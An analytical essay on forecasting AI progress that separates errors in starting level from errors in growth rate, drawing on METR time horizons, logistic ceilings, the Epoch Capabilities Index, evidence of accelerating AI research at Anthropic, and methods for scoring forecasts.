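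Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, reports that when the damped trend method was fitted to the 3,003 series in the third forecasting competition, it damped the trend in 84% of them and left it at full strength in about 12%. He considers it the most accurate simple extrapolation method on average, but warns that it may forecast too low for strongly trending series. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) describe their original approach as a pragmatic response to the results of the first competition. One explanation Gardner gives for why the method works is that a trend holds for a while and then restarts with a new slope. Each trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, where φ is the damping parameter, so it lasts nine periods when φ is 0.9 and one when φ is 0.5. The method earned its reputation on ordinary business and economic data, and probably few of those series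 grew tenfold in a year, as METR's time horizons recently have.

### From students to AI forecasters

None of these experiments included questions about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness", but this is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it explains much.

Many AI forecasters calculate instead of guessing, and computing 2^(t/D) keeps them from confusing doubling with adding. *In Equations We Trust?* found that people who know the compound-interest formula give less biased estimates even without a calculator. But the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research.

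Forecasters also tend to plot AI trends on logarithmic scales, where steady compounding is a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic chart should therefore remove much of the difficulty, but it may not remove damping, since Harvey and Reimers found that people flatten steep straight lines too. If damping depends on how steep the line looks, a forecaster might damp the same data less on a chart with a wider time axis. Damping would also be easy to miss on a logarithmic chart, because a line drawn 10% too shallow over ten doublings looks almost right but gives half the correct level.

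A single perceptual bias doesn't seem to explain the forecasting record. People who can't grasp compounding should underestimate anything that compounds, yet Metaculus forecasters overestimated the growth of computing power. They underestimated benchmark scores, which have a ceiling and so cannot compound for long.

A few cases do resemble the laboratory findings. Todd admits he read a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points instead of a doubling. The AI Digest respondents who expected AI revenue to double or triple were right to multiply but used too small a factor, much like Wagenaar's subjects. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected time horizons to keep growing during 2026 and their growth to slow sharply after that, as in a damped trend. But those experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. And Todd habitually split the difference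 between an old trend and a new one because he was unsure which would last, not because he misread a curve.

An experiment like Schonger and Sele's could help show whether forecasters misperceive compounding growth or expect the trend to fade. Researchers could tell half of a panel that time horizons double every 3.6 months and the other half that they grow tenfold a year, which is the same rate. Within each half, some members would forecast the horizon at a fixed date, and others would forecast when it will reach a fixed length. If the answers implied very different growth rates depending on the wording, misperception would be a likely cause. If they all implied the same slow growth, the panel would be expecting the trend to fade.

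## Can a speed-up or a levelling-off be seen before it happens?

The data usually show no sign that a trend is about to level off or speed up. Growth that will soon level off looks almost the same as growth that will continue, and a speed-up shows in a fitted trend only months after it begins. Knowing what drives the growth can give earlier warning, but people disagree about what drives AI progress.

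### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Forecasters often describe growth towards a ceiling with the S-shaped *logistic curve*:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of it, and r sets the speed. Differentiating gives dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), so the growth rate, as a share of the current level, is

r(1 − y/K).

Far below the ceiling, the growth rate is almost exactly r, and the curve is nearly exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% below its initial value, so a quantity that began by doubling every 12 months now doubles about every 13. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half its initial value.

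The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year 3 the three values are within 7% of each other, so measurement errors of 10% would hide the difference. By year 10 the highest is 11 times the lowest.

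Taking logarithms shows where the information about the ceiling sits:

ln y = ln A + rt + ln(1 − y/K), where A = K·exp(−r·t₀).

The first two terms give the straight line of steady growth. Early data determine A and r well, but many pairs of K and t₀ give the same A, and only the last term can distinguish them. When the latest data point is at a tenth of the ceiling, that term lowers it by about 10% and the point from a year earlier by about 5%. A line with a slightly smaller r and no ceiling fits such data nearly as well.

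In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. By the halfway point, however, the percentage growth rate has already fallen by half. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, which real series may not follow. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) recalls "blood and tears" from 22 years of fitting such curves to historical data.

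In 1975, Gordon Moore expected progress in computer chips to slow because one source of past growth was nearly exhausted. He did not need to see growth slowing first to make this forecast.

### A test can level off while ability keeps rising

The ceiling of a benchmark score is known in advance, at 100%, but it belongs to the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple model that keeps the test and the ability apart:

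score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. If capability rises in a straight line, the score follows a logistic curve and flattens near 100%, even though capability is still rising at the same rate.

The *log-odds* of the score undo this flattening. For a score p,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D),

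which rises in a straight line whenever capability does. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 68%. If ability itself were levelling off, the log-odds would flatten on hard benchmarks as well as easy ones, so a forecaster needs several benchmarks of different difficulty to tell the two cases apart.

Log-odds have their own weaknesses near the ends of the scale. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, the true ceiling is 95%. A score of 94% then gives odds of about 16 to 1, even though the model has solved 94 of every 95 solvable questions. Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom, since a model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. Chance errors also grow towards either end. With N questions and a score of p, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(N·p·(1 − p)), which for 500 questions is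 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 98%.

### What happens when the hard tasks run out

Time horizons have no built-in maximum, but the set of tasks behind them does. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the estimate in three steps. METR's researchers record how long human experts take on each task, from seconds to many hours. They then estimate how an AI model's chance of success depends on that human time, and read off the task length at which the chance is 50%. The fitted curve is another logistic one:

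log-odds of success = β(log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

The estimate works well when the model fails many of the tasks longer than H. If the model solves most of the longest tasks in the set, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate of the horizon has a firm lower limit but a very loose upper one.

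In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5, made by Anthropic, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged set, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the older set. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the estimate.

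More long tasks would help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

### One record, three doubling times

METR's January figures give three growth rates for time horizons, depending on where the record starts. The last column extends each rate from 320 minutes to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That is a 31-fold increase, or just under five doublings.

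| Data used | Doubling time | 95% interval | Time to reach 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (older tasks) | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | None given | 1.2 years |

Counted from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the arrival dates are July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027.

Choosing a window means trading stability against speed of response. Suppose the growth rate changed u years ago, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of W years of evenly spaced data. If f = u/W, the fitted slope reflects only f²(3 − 2f) of the change. A shorter window picks up more of it, but it contains fewer points over a shorter span, so the random error in the slope grows in proportion to 1/W^1.5. For a change that happened one year ago:

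| Length of window | Share of the change in the fitted slope | Random error, relative to six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 7% | 1 |
| 3 years | 26% | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 50% | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 100% | 14.7 |

A forecaster who used the full record since 2019 would barely notice that growth had changed a year ago. Using only the latest year would reveal the whole change, but also a lot of noise that looks just like it.

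METR's estimates show both problems. When METR moved to the new tasks, its estimate of how long horizons took to double fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. METR had revised the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 down by 35% and 57% and the horizon of GPT-5 up by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

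New models can also change a growth rate estimated over a short period. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR's fit to the whole period since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days on the older tasks, shorter than either of Greenblatt's estimates.

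These intervals are consistent with saturation as well as acceleration. If time horizons had already reached a tenth of some ceiling, a doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to about 146 days, which is well inside METR's interval for the period since 2023.

Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may also come from the scale. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models could move through that range quickly without improving faster. The best horizons passed through it between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at about 60 minutes. But growth stayed fast after horizons had passed an hour, and the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks cannot explain that.

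In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two January figures based on shorter windows of data. Their highest time horizon was 27 hours, 2.6 doublings short of a working month. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach a working month in September 2027, the same month projected in January from the data since 2023. The agreement is partly luck, because METR had changed the tasks again, which changed both the measured horizons and their growth rate.

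### How quickly an index of many benchmarks shows a change

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that doesn't depend on human completion times. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. No AI model has a score on every benchmark, but the scores overlap enough to place all the AI models on one scale. Two AI models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that were tested on the benchmarks used for each.

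On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. A year's progress therefore multiplies it by 7.6, a doubling about every 4 months.

They then tested a forecast that extended the capability trend from September 2024, and found it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a bad moment to forecast from, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A fit that allows one change of slope puts the change in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The miss looks larger when converted to a time horizon, because a year at the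 old slope instead of the new one falls short by 0.34 units, which makes the horizon about 3.5 times too short.

To see how soon such a change could be noticed, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled. With realistic noise, their procedure detected the change after two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no change at all, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled, and that the procedure always catches a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance is

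0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%.

A forecaster who had started at 50% would have ended at 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A procedure can also miss a real acceleration. They had set theirs to report accelerations of at least twofold, and the one in 2024 was just below that, at 1.95.

Epoch AI later found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared. It cautions that the benchmarks with a long enough record mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

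*General capability* (Lewis 2026) raises a more basic objection. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of ability, as one degree always means the same amount of heat. Without one, "accelerating" has no fixed meaning, because stretching the top of a scale turns a straight line into an upward curve. This is a serious problem for claims about gradual acceleration, but less so for claims about a sudden break. Stretching a scale smoothly changes the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In practice, though, the data are noisy, so analysts have to measure the slope over a year or more on each side, and over periods that long the choice of scale matters again.

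### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders see an AI model only when a company releases it, often months after the company began using it. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked with data from inside Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. The team estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

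Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

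The earlier period begins at about the time of the 2024 break, so the new acceleration is in addition to that one. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's models are now improving 3.7 times as fast as the best models did before 2024. Time horizons do not yet show a second doubling of the pace, since November's doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than January's figure for the period since 2024. But that series covers public models from every developer, and it may average over a longer period.

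A one-off jump could also look like acceleration. If a company doubles its pace, after six months it is six months ahead of the old trend, which is where a single jump worth six months would have put it. The two can be told apart only later, when the lead from the faster pace keeps growing. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, but that the unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

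METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies to the present, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Readers have to take both claims on trust because Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement is more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose that there were redactions.

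Few people seem to have seen the speed-up coming. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Even access to internal data may not have been enough to predict it. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models it had in mid-July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The *AI 2027* team had already brought its forecasts forward twice in 2026, and the assessment led it to do so again.

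### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

If AI is already making AI research faster, better AI could make it faster still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models of this feedback loop, many years of progress happen within months.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must already be getting if AI has doubled the overall pace. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. If compute grows at its old rate c and algorithms used to improve at rate a, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

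[2(c + a) − c] / a = 2 + c/a.

Cotra estimates this at about 2.5 to 3. The growth rates that Crox took from Epoch AI, 3.6-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for algorithms, give about 3.2.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling progress with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the present figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The two figures are close, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the calculated figure depends heavily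 on the assumed square root.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on two opposing effects. If each doubling of capability makes research 2^m times as productive and the next improvement 2^n times as hard to find, each doubling takes 2^(n − m) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if m is larger than n and slows down if m is smaller.

A small difference between m and n determines the long-run outcome but has little effect at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.93 years when m exceeds n by 0.1 and 1.07 years when m falls short of n by 0.1. The eleventh takes six months in the first case and two years in the second. Cotra's warning that simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year therefore depends on recent gains continuing to compound, which a year of data cannot establish.

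In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected, and progress roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments. That rules out the strongest versions of the compute-bottleneck argument, which Davidson has seen economists defend. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which extra labour cannot provide.

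Present data fit both a bottleneck and no bottleneck, for much the same reason that early data cannot fix the ceiling of a logistic curve. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast. Now suppose instead that 24% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run, cannot go any faster, while AI speeds up everything else tenfold. The overall speed-up is

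1 / (0.24 + 0.76/10) = 3.2,

which is the same. But if AI speeds up labour a hundredfold, the square-root rule gives 10 and the second model only 4. No amount of labour could take the second model past 4.2.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding counts against a compute bottleneck arriving very soon, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

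Judgement may be harder to speed up than labour. Developers can train AI by trial and error when a computer can check the result, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design any useful evaluations. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. But researchers there described "signs of life", and this kind of bottleneck can shrink. If AI learned to do half of the remaining 24% as fast as it does the rest, the upper limit on the speed-up would rise from about 4 to about 8.

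## How can claims about level and about growth be stated and scored separately?

A forecast of a growing quantity starts from some level and applies some rate, and either can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster assumes a starting level S′ and a growth factor G′, while the true values are S and G. The forecast is F = S′G′ and the outcome is O = SG. Dividing the outcome by the forecast and taking logarithms gives

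ln(O/F) = ln(S/S′) + ln(G/G′).

The first term on the right is the error in the starting level, and the second is the error in growth. A positive term means the forecaster's assumption for that quantity was too low. In logarithms the two terms add up exactly to the total error, but in dollars or hours some of the error comes from the two mistakes multiplying each other and can't be assigned to either one alone.

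### Splitting the error in the revenue forecast

The AI Digest survey's starting figure for AI companies' revenue, $4.7 billion, was out of date. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, of which OpenAI earned $5.5 billion and Anthropic $0.9 billion.

| | Assumed | Actual | Ratio | Log error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.36 | 0.31 |
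| Growth during 2025 | 3.4-fold | 4.75-fold | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 | 0.64 |

By this calculation, about half of the miss came from an out-of-date starting figure and half from underestimating growth.

However, the split assumes that respondents were forecasting 12 months of growth. The OpenAI part of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024, so a respondent who knew this was forecasting about 16 months. Growth of 3.4-fold over 16 months is 2.5-fold a year. Steady growth at that rate would have taken revenue from $4.7 billion in August to the true figure of $6.4 billion in December. On this reading, the level error was zero and the whole 0.64 was an error in growth. The doubling or tripling that many respondents expected fits 2.5 better than 3.4, but this is only weak evidence for this reading, because they may also have taken the old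 figure as current.

Respondents could also have misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies earned about $15 billion over the year, so $16 billion would have been a close forecast of the total. But this misreading was probably rare, since nine of the 33 explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. The organisers could have resolved these ambiguities by asking each respondent for a starting figure and its date.

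Errors in level and growth can also cancel. The survey at first gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers raised this to 71.7% several weeks later. The actual score was 80.9%. For someone who started from 55% and gave the median forecast of 88%, the level error was +0.73 and the growth error was −1.28 on the log-odds scale, for a total of −0.55. The growth forecast was therefore much worse than the total error suggests. The same growth from the correct starting score would have produced a forecast of 94%.

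### Measurement errors that shift a trend and errors that bend it

If every measured level is wrong by the same factor, all the dates shift but the doubling time stays the same, just as with a wrong starting level. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold error in level moves every date by 14 months.

Estimates of METR's time horizons differ much more in level than in growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits the data with a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It puts the best AI model's 80% horizon at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given about twice METR's figures for recent AI models. These estimates of the level span more than a factor of ten. But the refitted doubling time is 4.3 months, with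 a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which is close to METR's estimate.

The post also tried several shapes of growth, including steady doubling, accelerating growth and growth towards a ceiling. They all fit the existing data about equally well. Its forecasts for the 80% horizon show how differently a change in level and a change in the shape of growth affect dates:

| Change in the analysis | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
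| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower estimate of the level, with steady doubling | 20 months later | 20 months later |
| Accelerating growth instead of steady doubling | 12 months earlier | 34 months earlier |

The lower level delays both dates equally, while the shape of growth matters much more for the distant one. Someone forecasting a nearby threshold should therefore worry first about the current level, and someone forecasting a remote one should worry about the rate. (The post's summary says that the lower level moves timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly right under accelerating growth but too low under steady doubling.)

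ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, but it also shows how uncertain the level is. Allowing for errors in the human completion times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The one bias that the reanalysis could not test is that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Suppose AI models progress from 15-minute tasks to 32-hour tasks in 28 months, which is seven doublings of 4 months each. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the shortest, the 32-hour tasks would have taken the slower group 64 hours. AI would have made eight doublings in the same time, or one every 3.5 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

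Other errors mainly affect the newest models, so they bend the trend line instead of shifting it. METR (2026) listed several of these in a March note on its modelling assumptions. One was a mistake in the fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, while other models' horizons mostly changed by 5% to 10%. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

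The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR (2026) explains in a separate note on the limitations of time horizons that the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent measurements, because one curve with two parameters has to fit both easy and hard tasks.

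Correcting only the newest model's horizon can change a short-run growth rate considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 1 hour. Growth from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year means a doubling every 3.3 months, and lowering the 12 hours to 7.2 lengthens the doubling time to 4.2 months.

### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data can support the trends people fit to them. The audit covers 62 AI models and uses evidence available by 12 August 2026. Costa selected the models, so the audit's percentages describe that sample and not the whole field.

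METR's switch to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 changed the measured growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. If the new horizons were the old ones multiplied by a constant, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales would give a line with a slope of 1. For the seven AI models measured both ways, Costa found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Ten doublings on the old scale are then about twelve on the new one, which shortens the doubling time by 17%. METR's own estimates of the doubling time fell by 21% for the period since 2023 and by 18% for the period since 2024 when it changed the tasks.

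Seven models is a small sample, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 models measured both ways. The result can also depend on the choice of scale. For six models scored on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which looks like a pure shift, but 1.31 in percentage points.

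The audit also found that forecasters have little independent evidence about the rate. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements in the sample. Costa estimates that the sources contributed so unequally that the sample is equivalent to fewer than two equally used sources. Forecasts based on these data may agree because they share METR's tasks and methods. Growth is also hard to explain with these data, because only seven of the 62 models have both a published time horizon and an estimate of training compute. Developers of closed models often keep the compute secret, and none of the open models has a horizon.

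### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

With a collection of forecasts, a simple regression can separate a constant error from one that grows with the predicted change. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting the line

outcome = a + b × forecast + error.

If the forecasts are unbiased and make good use of the available information, a should be 0 and b should be 1. To apply this to growth, we can measure both the forecast and the outcome in doublings from the forecaster's assumed starting level. Any error in that level then appears in the measured outcome.

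| Forecast doublings | Outcomes A | Outcomes B | Outcomes C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Fitted a | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fitted b | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In case A the forecasts are always one doubling too low, as happens when every assumed starting level is half the true one. In case B the starting levels are right, but growth is always one and a half times as fast as forecast. In case C the forecaster exaggerates the differences between quantities, so the low forecasts are too low and the highest one is too high.

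The regression has to predict outcomes from forecasts. Good forecasts vary less than outcomes, so predicting forecasts from outcomes would make even a sensible forecaster look too cautious.

Real collections of forecasts are often too small for this test. The AI Digest survey, for example, had only four benchmarks scored in percentages. In log-odds, the regression gives a = 0.88 and b = 0.69, but the 95% interval for b runs from about −1.1 to 2.4. That interval is compatible with ideal forecasts, with forecasts that were far too timid, and with forecasts that contained no information.

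### Testing whether someone can call the direction

In 1992 Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a test of whether a forecaster predicts directions better than chance. It compares the share of correct calls with the share expected if the calls had nothing to do with the outcomes. If a quantity rises in a share p of cases and the forecaster predicts a rise in a share q, that expected share is

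pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 calls on whether growth in various AI measures will speed up or slow down. Growth speeds up in 12 cases, and the forecaster predicts a speed-up in 14. The share of calls expected to be right by luck is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If the forecaster gets 16 right, or 80%, the result is 2.7 standard errors above that. This approximation overstates the result a little with so few calls, but an exact calculation still puts the chance of doing so well by luck at about 2%. A forecaster who always predicted a speed-up would get 12 right, as many as expected by luck, and would earn no credit.

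Predicting that AI will improve earns no credit on this test, because the actual and expected shares of correct calls are both 100%. Predicting whether the *rate* of improvement will rise or fall is hard enough to show skill. For example, a forecast in early 2025 that time horizons would grow faster than before would have been right, even though the 8-hour horizon Greenblatt had thought possible by August was 3.5 times too high.

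The test ignores the size of the changes, and it treats the calls as independent, which calls about related benchmarks are not.

### What a pace multiplier leaves open

A pace multiplier is actual progress divided by forecast progress. It is easy to understand, but it depends on where the analyst starts counting and on what scale. For the revenue forecast, at least four answers are defensible:

| How the analyst counts progress | Pace multiplier |
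| --- | --- |
| In dollars, both from $4.7 billion | 2.3 |
| In logarithms, both from $4.7 billion | 1.5 |
| In logarithms, each from its own starting level | 1.3 |
| As above, but with the forecast covering 16 months | 1.7 |

Counting both from the forecaster's starting level mixes the level error into the pace. Only the last two isolate growth, and they differ because the forecast period is uncertain.

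The grading of *AI 2027* had the same problem with its measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, for which the team had assumed too high a starting level. The AI Futures Project says that the speed-up still grew significantly during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. It was probably too harsh as a grade for growth, but the scenario did overstate how much AI was already helping, and a separate score for level should count that against it.

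A multiplier is also a poor guide to future dates unless the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Repeating the constant-pace calculation with their later figure of 75% gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

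### Checking ranges

If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the outcome. Chance matters more when there are only a few. With 20 independent ranges, we would expect 16 to contain the outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster will get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, but 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

If forecasters gave separate ranges for level and growth, we could tell which they were too sure about. The revenue ranges in the AI Digest survey were too narrow, but they covered only final revenue, so we can't tell from them whether respondents were too sure of the starting figure or of the growth.

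The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini created a public questionnaire to make people commit to forecasts about AI's future. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that many people hold very confident opinions on the subject and would have been equally confident five years earlier. Carlini's main finding on how the forecasts had fared in 2025 was that respondents had been overconfident. The respondents were volunteers, but the result agrees with the narrow ranges that experts gave for energy costs.

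Coverage alone is easy to game, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the outcome. The *interval score* prevents this by penalizing wide ranges as well as misses, with lower scores being better. For a range meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width of the range plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Cotra's January forecast gave a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours, from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Its score is the width of the range, 1.4 doublings, plus 5 points for each doubling by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. An outcome of 27 hours would score 1.4, and an outcome of 100 hours would score 8.0. A wider range of 10 to 80 hours would score 3.0 and 4.6 for the same outcomes. The narrower range is better only if the forecaster has good reason to think that 100 hours is unlikely.

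### How to ask for a forecast

A questionnaire could separate level and growth from the start. For time horizons, it might go as follows.

1. Give the current best level, with its date, its source and the version of the test, and ask the forecaster to confirm or correct it.
2. Ask for the current doubling time, as a median and an 80% range.
3. Ask for the chance that the rate will change substantially before the end of the forecast, and how fast growth would then be.
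4. Ask for the level at a fixed date, and also for the date at which a fixed level will be reached.
5. Show the forecaster any conflict between the answers and ask which to change.
6. Record what a plain extrapolation would have predicted, and score the forecaster against it.

The first two answers determine how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. If σ_L is the standard deviation of the level in doublings and σ_R that of the rate in doublings per year, and the two errors are independent, the variance after h years is

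σ_L² + h²σ_R².

The random-walk formula adds a term for future shocks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a σ_L of about 0.54. A forecaster whose 80% range for the doubling time is 3 to 5 months has a σ_R of about 0.62. With these values, the level is the larger source of uncertainty for about the first ten months, and the rate is larger after that.

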